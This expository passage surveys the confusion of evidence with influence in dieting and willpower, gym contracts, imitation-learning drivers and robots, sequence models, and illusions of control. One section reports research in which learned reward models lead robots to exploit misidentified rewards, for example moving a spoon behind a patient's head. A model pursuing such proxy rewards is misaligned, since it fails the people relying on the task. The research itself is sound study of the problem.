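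Even a self-aware dieter never eats dessert if they care enough about what the choice would reveal about them. Refusing then reveals nothing about their appetite, because they would refuse however strong it was, but a single lapse would be a very bad sign. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, where washing never proves that the hands are clean but failing to wash proves that they are dirty.

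The model also explains some broken resolutions. Suppose the dieter decides in advance, when there is only a one-in-ten chance that the restaurant has dessert. The expected pleasure of eating falls to a tenth of its value, but the news from the decision is immediate and keeps its full value. The dieter therefore resolves to refuse, however strong the pull of dessert. If the resolution isn't binding and the dessert arrives, they will still eat it half the time.

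None of this requires a mistake about what the act can influence. Refusing dessert does cause the dieter to feel better about themselves, so even a causal reasoner could refuse it for that reason. The dieter would be mistaken only if they thought refusing had reduced their appetite. The students in the cold-water experiment may also have found the relief worth the pain, but most of them got that relief because they didn't notice what they were doing.

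### Paying for good news

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested whether people would give up money for this kind of comfort. They asked 85 Princeton students to classify 100 Korean characters, none of which the students knew, as more "male-like" or "female-like". An answer was correct if it matched what most people in an earlier group had said, and each correct answer earned two cents.

In a second round, the students saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they had to guess whether it would be male or female, which they could only get right by chance. They then saw the character and classified it again. A correct guess and a correct classification each earned two cents, and the students got no feedback until the end.

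The researchers also offered $40 to each of the top three students, judging one group on the accuracy of their classifications and the other on the accuracy of their guesses. A student who had guessed "male" could classify a female-looking character as male and feel that the guess had been right. But this couldn't make the guess correct, and the student risked losing two cents on the classification.

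| Second classification | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before, and matches the guess | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Changed to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Same as before, and contradicts the guess | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Changed to contradict the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |

Students switched toward their guess more often than away from it, by 6.6 percentage points in the first group and 14.8 in the second. If they had just been indecisive, they would have switched about equally often in each direction. The share of students with a statistically significant bias rose from 53% to 73%. The 30 students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate in the first round, at 66.2%, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second.

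The difference between the groups fits the model, but it could also arise if people tend to repeat an answer they have just given, since a bonus for classifying accurately gives them a reason to resist that tendency. The experiment doesn't fully separate this explanation from a wish for good news.

Confidence ratings suggest that self-deception works better when it is moderate than when it is strong. Students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess, but those with the strongest bias did not. The strongly biased students confirmed 76% of their guesses, too many to be believable for random guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that these students knew, at some level, that the confirmations were worthless, but kept confirming because admitting their errors would have ended any hope of the bonus. The researchers inferred this from the ratings and didn't measure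 awareness directly.

### Willpower as self-prediction

The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases a theory of willpower on the idea that people's choices are evidence about their future behaviour. In *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, Prelec (2011) retells an example from John Monterosso and Ainslie about a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing a cigarette today seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. Refusing it seems worth the effort only if she is unsure whether she will smoke in the future.

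In Ainslie's account, the smoker treats today's choice as a precedent. If she gives in now, she should expect to give in to similar temptations later, so she stands to lose her hope of quitting. This makes a small choice feel as important as the whole series of choices it belongs to.

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) model how people keep promises to themselves, such as diets and savings targets. They assume that temptation makes people give too much weight to the present, that people don't know exactly how strong their will is, and that they later remember their actions better than the strength of their cravings.

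Here is an example with invented numbers. On each morning of a weekend, a smoker decides whether to try to go without cigarettes that day. Not trying is worth 12, and trying but giving up in the afternoon is worth 14. Holding out until evening is worth 21 minus 4 for the craving, or 17. But in the morning, not trying feels worth 15 because its pleasure is immediate. In the afternoon, the craving feels as if it should subtract 5 for a strong-willed smoker and 8 for a weak-willed one.

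Holding out is worth 7 more than giving up, before the craving. If the weekend had only one day, a strong-willed smoker would therefore hold out and a weak-willed one would give in. Someone who doesn't know which type they are will try only if the probability *p* that they are strong-willed satisfies

$$17p+14(1-p)\ge 15$$

which means that *p* must be at least 1/3.

Suppose a weak-willed smoker starts the weekend with *p* = 1/2. If they give in on Saturday and remember it, they will conclude that they are weak-willed and won't try on Sunday, which leaves them with 12 instead of 14. Holding out on Saturday feels like a net loss of 1 at the time, but it prevents a loss of 2 on Sunday, so they hold out. If they had only a 40% chance of remembering a lapse, the expected gain from holding out would be 0.8, which is less than 1, so they would give in.

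### When evidence becomes influence

In this example, Saturday's lapse lowers the smoker's confidence, which stops them from trying on Sunday. The lapse has a real effect, so the smoker isn't confusing evidence with influence. The effect works through memory, so if the smoker forgot the lapse overnight, it would do no harm on Sunday.

In the cold-water experiment, the act could not affect what the students cared about in this way, because a student's heart is the same whether or not they remember the test. The same goes for Calvinists, who believed that God had decided before their birth whether they would be saved. The sociologist Max Weber argued that they lived strictly because good conduct was a sign of salvation, even though it couldn't earn it. Prelec considers this the same psychological mechanism that keeps the smoker from lighting up. But unlike the Calvinist's salvation, the smoker's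 future can still depend on what they come to believe about themselves.

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy defends the Calvinist's reasoning as a second form of rationality, for cases in which people can't know what causes their future. His position is close to the evidential side of the dispute over Newcomb's problem. A causal reasoner in the position of Bénabou and Tirole's smoker would also resist the urge to smoke, so the smoker's choice doesn't need Dupuy's defence.

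Restraint influences the smoker's later behaviour when they choose it freely. Bénabou and Tirole show that if someone else enforces good behaviour on the first day, the person learns nothing about their own will. Someone who starts with low confidence may then never try on their own. They argue that strict parents can therefore hold back a child's self-control.

The best evidence that Bénabou and Tirole cite is an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001). The researchers found, for each participant, a smaller sum today that the participant preferred to a larger sum in six days. They then said that the same choice would come up four more times over the next 40 days, and that the participant could choose freely each time. A third of the participants switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers also suggested that the first choice was the best guide to the later ones,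 46% switched, although the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84% chose the larger sums.

So thinking about a series of choices can make people more patient. But the experiment doesn't show that being patient the first time made anyone more patient later. Some participants may have overestimated how much their first choice would influence their later ones, and benefited from the mistake.

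Self-prediction can also make people too strict. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone with little confidence may treat every minor decision as a test of willpower, even when restraint isn't worth it. They link this to workaholism, miserliness and anorexia. They also cite an experiment in which about a quarter of participants chose a luxury such as a massage over a cash prize of equal or greater value. Those participants said they would have spent the cash on something sensible, like the rent.

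### Overestimating one's future self

People also plan as if today's intentions settled what they will do later. The incoherent planner in the mountain race underrated its own later choices, and these people overrate theirs. Economists usually describe the underlying problem as *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In the standard formula, the value of a plan is

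$$U=u_0+\beta\sum_{t\ge 1}\delta^t u_t$$

where $u_0$ is today's utility, $u_t$ is the utility *t* days from now, and δ is ordinary patience. Present bias means that β is below 1, so everything after today counts for less. A *naive* planner expects this bias to be gone by tomorrow, while a *sophisticated* one knows that it will still be there.

Suppose each visit to the gym takes a person effort worth $6 on the day and brings health benefits worth $10 later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. When the person plans next month's visits, they discount the effort and the benefit equally, so each visit looks worthwhile. On the day, the effort counts in full but the benefit counts only half, so the visit is worth −6 + 5 = −$1 and the person stays at home.

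Now suppose the gym offers ten visits for a fee of $30, due at the end of the month. The naive planner expects to gain 10 × $4 − $30 = $10 and signs up, but never goes and loses $30. The sophisticated planner has the same preferences but doesn't sign. They would sign if the contract also charged them $2 immediately for each missed visit, since going would then be better than staying at home.

A small overestimate can do as much harm as a large one. The naive planner expects a future β of 1, but anyone who expects a value above 0.6 would make the same mistake. Signing the contract commits them to paying, and they wrongly assume it also settles ten later decisions.

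Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found a similar pattern in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), which followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They therefore paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10. On average, they gave up $600 in savings over their membership.

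The clubs also charged monthly members more than annual members for the right to cancel at any time, yet the monthly members were 17% more likely to stay enrolled for over a year. A sophisticated planner might choose a flat fee deliberately, because it makes each extra visit free, but it is hard to see why people who expected to stay that long would pay extra for the right to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that members were probably overconfident, either about their future self-control or about how efficiently they would handle tasks like cancelling. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) also found that people greatly overpredicted how often they would go to a gym.

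Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin measured people's expectations directly, which gym records don't do, in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Participants chose how much tedious transcription to do at various wages, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later date. They also predicted what they would choose when that date arrived, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their choices implied a β of about 0.83, so effort today counted about 1.2 times as much as effort later. But their predictions were close to those of someone with no present bias.

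People also misjudge how well they will resist a craving they don't currently feel. Loran Nordgren, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt call this *restraint bias* in their 2009 paper, *The Restraint Bias*. In one of their experiments, students entering or leaving a cafeteria chose a snack and could earn money by bringing it back uneaten a week later. Students who had just eaten chose more tempting snacks than hungry students did, and were more likely to eat them.

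In another of their experiments, smokers took a fake test and were told they had either high or low self-control. They then watched a film about smoking and could earn more by keeping a cigarette closer to hand without lighting it. Those who believed they had high self-control exposed themselves to more temptation and were about three times as likely to smoke. Both experiments had fewer than 100 participants, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

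This seems to conflict with Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which confidence improves self-control. But in their model, confidence affects only a smoker's decision whether to try. The smokers in the experiment could also choose how much temptation to face, and those who overestimated their self-control chose more than they could resist.

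## Learners that mistake correlation for influence

When a program learns from records of someone else's choices, the records show only which things happened together, and many different causes could have produced them. *Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on a variable that correlates with the right action or outcome but doesn't cause it. Such a learner can do very well on recorded data and then fail once its own actions start to affect its inputs.

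### The brake light

In *imitation learning*, a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains it to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks trained this way to drive. One sees the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but the network that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

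Suppose a recorded trip has 1,000 images and five stops, each lasting 20 images, and the light is on in an image only if the driver was braking in the previous one. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the beginning and end of each stop, so it matches the driver's action in 99% of the images. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the light off will never brake.

The brake light correlates with braking because a driver who was braking a moment ago probably still has a reason to. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake. De Haan and colleagues therefore want the imitator to learn what the expert would do under intervention, $P(\text{action}\mid do(\text{image}))$, where someone sets each part of the image independently of the others. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this requires knowing which parts of the image cause the expert's actions.

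### More information, worse driving

To test this, de Haan and colleagues used a simulated car on a hill, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to the program's input, for instance as a small number in the corner of the Atari screen. Programs given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them, even though a program can ignore extra information. In Pong, the program given the extra number was better at predicting the expert's moves on recordings not used in training, but played worse.

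Dequan Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that saw the car's recent positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. But when driving, it covered only about half the distance the other network did and had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with the other's 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of the error the *copycat problem*, because the program has mostly learned to repeat its last action.

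### Searching for the real causes

In their remedy, De Haan and colleagues first train a single network to act under every hypothesis about which inputs cause the expert's action. With *n* inputs there are $2^n$ hypotheses, since each input either is a cause or isn't. During training, they hide a random set of inputs each time and tell the network which ones are hidden.

They then intervene to find the right set of inputs. They can run the policy with different inputs hidden and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the hypotheses disagree most. A simple linear model estimates how much each input helps, so they don't have to try every combination.

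In the hill and hopping robot tasks, this method found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs. In the Atari games, trial runs also helped, but asking the expert didn't. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor measure of how well an agent will score.

The search also needs each input to stand for one thing. When the researchers scrambled the hill car's inputs so that each mixed several facts, its performance dropped. Camera images have this problem on a much larger scale. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot policy that turns images into 153,600 numbers, too many to try every hypothesis. The policy still searches for a good set of inputs, and it outperforms the same kind of policy without the search.

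### Current robots and cars

The problem persists in newer systems. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the previous-action test on 15 Atari games, and behavioural cloning scored lower in every one. In Demon Attack, its score fell from 734 to 263. The researchers also tracked where human players looked and trained the network to attend to the same places, which raised the score to 437. The method assumes that people look at what matters to their decision, and the researchers say it isn't designed to stop a program from copying its own past actions.

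Robots often need to remember what they have done, so designers can't always hide the past from them. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory. One policy saw only the current images, and another also saw a series of past ones. A third saw the current images and a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, which a separate vision-language model picked out.

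| Task | Current images only | With past images | With key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in a set of drawers | 11% | 0% | 33% |
| Serve two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 7% | 21% | 56% |

The robot did worse at two tasks when it could see past observations, even though neither task can be done reliably without them. In the marshmallow task, it sometimes closed its gripper on nothing and then made the dropping motion anyway, as if replaying a demonstration.

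Sobol Mark and colleagues blame the shortage of varied histories in the data more than the way the network learns. In a simulated task where the robot enters a password, they trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which it needed to remember. Its reports became more accurate on the expert's recordings, but on its own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Predicting longer sequences of actions at once reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On the mug task, a policy with past images matched the one with key moments once it had enough demonstrations.

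In the brake-light example, a program would likewise stop trusting the light if its data included enough moments when the light was on and the driver shouldn't brake. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies this fix to a robot. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf with one of two motions, depending on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations each motion mostly went with one background colour. A method called Cupid traced the robot's failures to the misleading demonstrations, and rebalancing them raised its success rate to 84%. A rival method made the same kind of error as the robot when it attributed the failures to the stacked book, which only correlated with them.

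Standard tests of self-driving cars can easily miss this problem. An *open-loop* test compares a program's choices with recorded ones, while a *closed-loop* test lets the program drive. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that systems that do well in open-loop tests often do much worse in closed-loop ones, and attributes this to causal confusion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that some planners get competitive scores from the car's motion and navigation instructions, without looking at the road. Newer systems built on vision-language models score better, but the paper argues that the usual driving measures can't show whether these systems understand causes or have found new shortcuts.

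### Rewards that track the wrong thing

A program can also learn the wrong goal. Many systems learn a *reward model* from people's preferences instead of copying an expert. The model trains on pairs of trajectories and learns to score the preferred one higher. A second program then learns to act in ways that maximise that score.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot arms. They generated the preferences from a known reward, so that they could check the result:

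| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the learning program's bad behaviour a higher score than it gave the behaviour trained on the true reward, so the program had not simply failed to find the best behaviour.

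Nearly all the recorded trajectories for the feeding robot approached the patient's mouth from the front. On this data, a rule that rewards a small distance between spoon and mouth ranks trajectories the same way as one that rewards moving the spoon as far back as possible. But when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the first rule measures the distance as 20 and the second as −20, so the second scores this position higher than feeding the patient. The reward model had learned something close to the second rule, so the robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

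The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the recorded data. A weak correlation is enough to cause this when a program can push the variable far beyond its range in the data. The robot did control its speed, but speed wasn't what made people prefer a trajectory. This is the same mistake as forcing down a barometer's mercury to bring on a storm.

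Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching robot, but it couldn't help with the spoon, whose position does matter. Missing inputs also did harm. In another feeding test, the reward model had no information about the food, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant inputs. A robot with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the robot needed that information to learn the goal but not to carry out the task. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising behaviour that strayed from the training data, but the robot exploited the penalty and did even worse.

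### An expert who knows something hidden

The network that relied on the brake light could have used its view of the road instead, but sometimes the expert acts on a fact that the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this affects a *sequence model*, a program that predicts the next item in a sequence, such as a language model.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include how the expert knew.

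As a predictor, the model does everything right. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, it works out by Bayes' rule that the prize is there:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{opens 1})=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

Now suppose someone uses the model to choose a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. The choice becomes part of the sequence, and the model applies the same formula to it. The model then predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*, the error of treating one's own actions as evidence about facts one has not observed.

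The prize's location is a confounder. It causes the expert's choice and also what the expert finds, but it has no effect on the model's choice. The correct update therefore treats the model's own action as an intervention, which leaves the probability of each location where it was:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid do(\text{opens 1}))=P(\text{prize in 1})=\tfrac12$$

The model mistakenly applies the correlation between the expert's choices and the prize to its own choices. Evidential decision theory isn't at fault here. An evidential reasoner that knew it was choosing blindly would also give a probability of one half, because its own choices don't correlate with the prize.

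With a single choice, the delusion does no harm, since the model wins half the time whatever it believes. It becomes harmful when the model has a chance to learn more, because the model would decline to pay even a small fee to look inside the box before opening it.

### Five slot machines

Ortega and colleagues also work through a case with repeated choices. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model must imitate the expert without knowing which machine is best. Writing θ for the best machine, *a* for the action and *o* for the outcome, the two ways of updating are

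$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$
$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The formulas differ only in $P(a\mid\theta)$, which counts the action itself as evidence. Suppose the model plays machine 3. Here is how that changes the odds that machine 3 is the best one, relative to any other machine:

| Result | Action treated as an intervention | Action treated as evidence |
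|---|---|---|
| Win | Multiplied by 3 | Multiplied by 18 |
| Loss | Divided by 3 | Multiplied by 2 |

The deluded model raises its probability for a machine every time it plays that machine, even when it loses. After one loss on machine 3, the probability rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

In three sample runs of 20 plays each, the deluded model settled on the best machine once and on the wrong machine twice. In one run it played the same poor machine 19 times and never tried the best one. When the model treated its own actions as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

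According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the delusion does a lot of damage when the expert's choices reveal more about the hidden fact than the outcomes do, as when a very consistent expert acts in a highly random world. It does less when outcomes are more informative. If the best slot machine paid out 99% of the time and the others 1%, a single loss would outweigh the false evidence from choosing that machine.

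Ortega and colleagues suggest that self-delusion contributes to some of language models' false statements. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" when it can't identify a paper's author. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew the name, so when the model reads back its own guess, it treats the guess as correct and bases later statements on it.

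To avoid this delusion, a language model would at least have to respond differently to its own words than to other people's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that models trained further after their initial training on text do this. They predict more confidently after text they wrote themselves than after text by other models, even when all the models are playing the same character, such as a pirate. But this doesn't show that they avoid the delusion, since a deluded model would also become more confident after reading its own guess.

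### Practice with an expert's corrections

For models that learn from data, Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training. In each practice round, the model chooses a box without being given the prize's location. The expert, who knows the location, then names the box they would have opened, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that answer. But the sequence continues with the model's own choice, and the model learns to predict the result of that choice.

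This works because the model makes its practice choices without knowing where the prize is, so they don't correlate with the prize's location. After enough rounds, it predicts a 50% chance of a prize whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model trained this way learns to treat its own past actions as interventions.

An algorithm called DAgger collects similar corrections, but its purpose is to train the learner in situations that its own mistakes lead to. This also helps with the brake light, because the expert says to brake when the learner approaches a pedestrian with the light off. However, in de Haan and colleagues' tests, DAgger needed hundreds of corrections for the hill car and tens of thousands for the hopping robot to match what their own search achieved with far fewer.

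Recordings can't replace the live expert. If the model picks box 2 but the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't show what should happen next. A recording that starts with box 2 doesn't show it either, because the prize was in box 2 in that case. Collecting more recordings doesn't help. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

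The corrections also don't supply the hidden fact, so a model that can open only one box still finds the frog half the time. Douglas and colleagues show this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, while the other five change, and only the experts know their correct settings. A model trained on the experts' games wrongly expected the lock to open after it had set all the switches. Retraining on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, cut their measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18 without expert help. Its success rate rose only from 16% to 17%.

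Developers can instead stop the expert from using what the learner can't see. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues did this in *LEAD* (2025) with a driving simulator, where the expert is usually a program with full access to the simulation. When that expert brakes for a pedestrian outside the learner's view, the learner sees a car braking for no apparent reason. The researchers made the expert ignore anything the learner's cameras couldn't see and slow down in darkness or heavy rain. The expert drove as well as before, and the learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes but only by about one point on short ones. Developers can't make a human expert ignore what they know in the same way.

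### When records reveal the effects of actions

Bareinboim and colleagues call conditioning *seeing* and intervening *doing*. They add a third activity, *imagining*, which means considering what would have happened otherwise, such as whether hard braking prevented an accident. Records of other agents are enough for seeing, but using them to learn what an action would do also requires assumptions about causes.

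Suppose that in a second game both boxes start empty and a prize appears in whichever one the player opens. The records from the two games are identical, since every player opens a box and finds a prize. But someone who picks a box at random wins half the time in the original game and every time in the new one. A learner couldn't work out which game it was in from these records, however many it had.

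Researchers say that data *identify* the effect of an action when the data and the causal assumptions together leave only one possible answer. The most common route is to record the confounders, written *z*, and average over them:

$$P(y\mid do(a))=\sum_z P(y\mid a,z)\,P(z)$$

This requires that *z* account for everything that makes the action and the outcome correlate, apart from the action's own effect. It also requires records of each action at each value of *z*.

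The clinic in the first section met only one of these requirements. Even a program that knew every patient's age would have no evidence about how the first treatment affects younger patients, because nobody below 0.8 on the age scale received it. If the physicians had switched treatments for one patient in ten at random, the records would show that the first treatment cures everyone below 0.4 and nobody older. Averaging over all ages would then give the correct cure rate of 40%.

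An imitator can sometimes manage with less, because it only has to do as well as the expert. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a test for causal diagrams. An action passes if the learner can see enough that no hidden fact links the expert's choice to the outcome, or if later actions make it irrelevant. Suppose players choose a box, then a screen shows where the prize is, and only a second choice counts. The learner always wins by copying the expert's second choice, even though it can't copy the first.

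When an agent can't identify an effect from the records, it has to experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe ways to start with estimates from confounded records and correct them using the agent's own trials, so the records may still help the agent find an answer sooner.

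## Learning from experience which outcomes respond to action

An agent can test whether it influences an outcome by acting on some occasions, doing nothing on others, and comparing how often the outcome occurs in each case. The comparison can mislead an agent that acts nearly every time, or whose actions happen to coincide with another cause of the outcome.

### The contingency rule

Psychologists call the result of this comparison the *contingency*, written Δp:

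$$\Delta p=P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{act})-P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no act})$$

A value of 1 means the outcome happens whenever the agent acts and never otherwise. A value of 0 means acting makes no difference, and a negative value means acting tends to prevent the outcome.

Suppose a person can press a button in each of 100 rounds, and a light comes on in 80% of rounds whatever they do. They press in 80 rounds:

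| | Light comes on | Light stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 64 | 16 |
| Don't press | 16 | 4 |

A person presses a button in 80 of 100 rounds. A light comes on in 64 of those 80 rounds and in 16 of the 20 without a press. The rate is 80% in both cases, so Δp, the difference between the two rates, is 0. But the press and the light coincide in 64 of the 100 rounds, so the button may well seem to work. If the person pressed in only 20 rounds and the light came on 20% of the time whether or not they pressed, Δp would still be 0, but the press and the light would coincide in only four rounds.

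*Reducing the causal illusion* (2025) reports that false beliefs about causes are strongest when the supposed cause and the outcome are both frequent, as in the first case. One explanation is that people give too little weight to what happens when they don't act. Someone who gave rounds without a press half their proper weight would estimate the button's influence as 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 with the frequent light and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 with the rare one.

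Acting in most rounds also makes the comparison less reliable, even for someone who weighs everything correctly. With the frequent light, the estimate of Δp is typically off by about 0.08 if the person presses in 50 rounds, but by 0.18 if they press in 95, because only five rounds then show what happens without a press. Someone who presses in every round has no such rounds to compare with, so they can't calculate Δp.

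People who want an outcome have a reason to act often. In *Illusion of Control* (1996), Helena Matute compared people who were trying to obtain an outcome with people who were trying to find out, like scientists, how much control they had. Only the second group detected that the outcome didn't depend on their actions.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

The term "illusion of control" comes from *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975), which defines it as expecting a higher probability of success than the true odds justify. Langer predicted that people would be too confident in a game of chance if it resembled a game of skill, for instance if it let them make a choice or had them face a competitor.

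*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best-known test. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. The experimenter let 27 of them choose their ticket and assigned tickets to the other 26. When the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. In another of Langer's studies, participants learned their three lottery numbers either over several days or all at once. They could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

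Keeping a ticket doesn't prove that someone expects it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the people who chose their tickets in Langer's study may have liked the football player pictured on them, or feared the regret of selling a winner. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and measured beliefs more directly, for example by asking people how likely they were to win. In the first experiment, people who chose their own numbers rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people with assigned numbers.

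A few of the later experiments did find a difference, but Klusowski and colleagues traced it to beliefs that people held before they chose. Such beliefs can produce a difference even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30% of people think the middle one of three tickets is the luckiest. If everyone chooses, all of these people take the middle ticket, so 30% of choosers think they hold the best one. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only a third of these people get the middle ticket, so only 10% of all participants think they hold the best one.

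In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. They told participants that one of three boxes held a prize and that all three had equal chances. Still, 20.7% of participants who hadn't yet received a box gave unequal estimates, as did 22.2% of those with an assigned box and 22.0% of those who had chosen one. Unequal estimates were more common among people who believed in things like fate and horoscopes, and among those with more severe gambling problems.

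Someone who thinks the second box is lucky misjudges its odds. They needn't think their choice affects where the prize is, so their mistake is about chance, not their own influence. Clark and Wohl defend part of Langer's account by pointing out that real lottery players often pick birthdays and other special numbers. These players are acting on a false belief they already hold, but making the choice may still strengthen their feeling that the game involves more than luck.

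### Lights and medicines

In some tasks, researchers ask people directly how much control a button gives them over a light. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson made these tasks famous in 1979 with experiments in which the button often had no effect on the light. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* reports that students overestimated their control more when the light came on often, and that many later experiments found the same.

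Alloy and Abramson also found that depressed students judged their control accurately, which led to the popular idea that depression makes people more realistic. Later studies have given that finding little support. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* (2018) found the illusion of control in depressed and non-depressed people alike. A 2022 study repeated the task with 248 online workers and 134 students, according to HealthDay. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports that people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in one group, while symptoms predicted no particular bias in the other.

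Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013), in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, used a medical story instead of a light. They recruited 49 people in treatment for pathological gambling and 51 visitors to their laboratory's website. Each participant played a doctor who chose whether to give an unproven drug to each of 100 fictitious patients. Patients recovered 80% of the time whether or not they received the drug.

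On average, the gamblers rated the drug's effectiveness at 70.6 out of 100 and the other participants rated it at 57.2, although the correct answer was 0. The more often people gave the drug, the more effective they thought it was. But the two groups gave it about equally often, to 63% and 60% of patients, so the gamblers' higher rating didn't come from seeing more coincidences. Since the task didn't involve gambling, Orgaz and colleagues suggest that gamblers may overestimate their influence in daily life too. The experiment can't show whether this tendency leads people to gamble or develops as they gamble.

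A scale that runs from 0 to 100 can record errors in only one direction, and *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023) argues that such scales exaggerate the illusion. This makes the size of both ratings doubtful, but it doesn't readily explain the gap between the groups, because both used the same scale.

### Telling control from coincidence

People are quite good at detecting real influence. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024) notes that their ratings follow the strength of a real contingency, and that the consistent error occurs when the contingency is zero.

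*When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024) measured accuracy and bias separately. In each round, 371 students clicked on a circle and then gained points, lost points or saw no change. Half of the time the click caused the result, and otherwise the result occurred by itself. The students had to report whether they had caused it, and the program told them whether they were right. By the second half of the session, about 80% of their answers were correct. They claimed responsibility too often, especially when they had gained points.

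Some false claims of control may be reasonable readings of misleading evidence. If a light comes on at random half the time and someone presses in 20 of 40 rounds, the Δp they observe will typically differ from the true value of 0 by about 0.16. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) tested whether people respond to chance correlations like these. Forty-eight adults made circular hand movements they couldn't see while watching a dot on a screen. The dot either followed the hand or replayed a movement from an earlier round.

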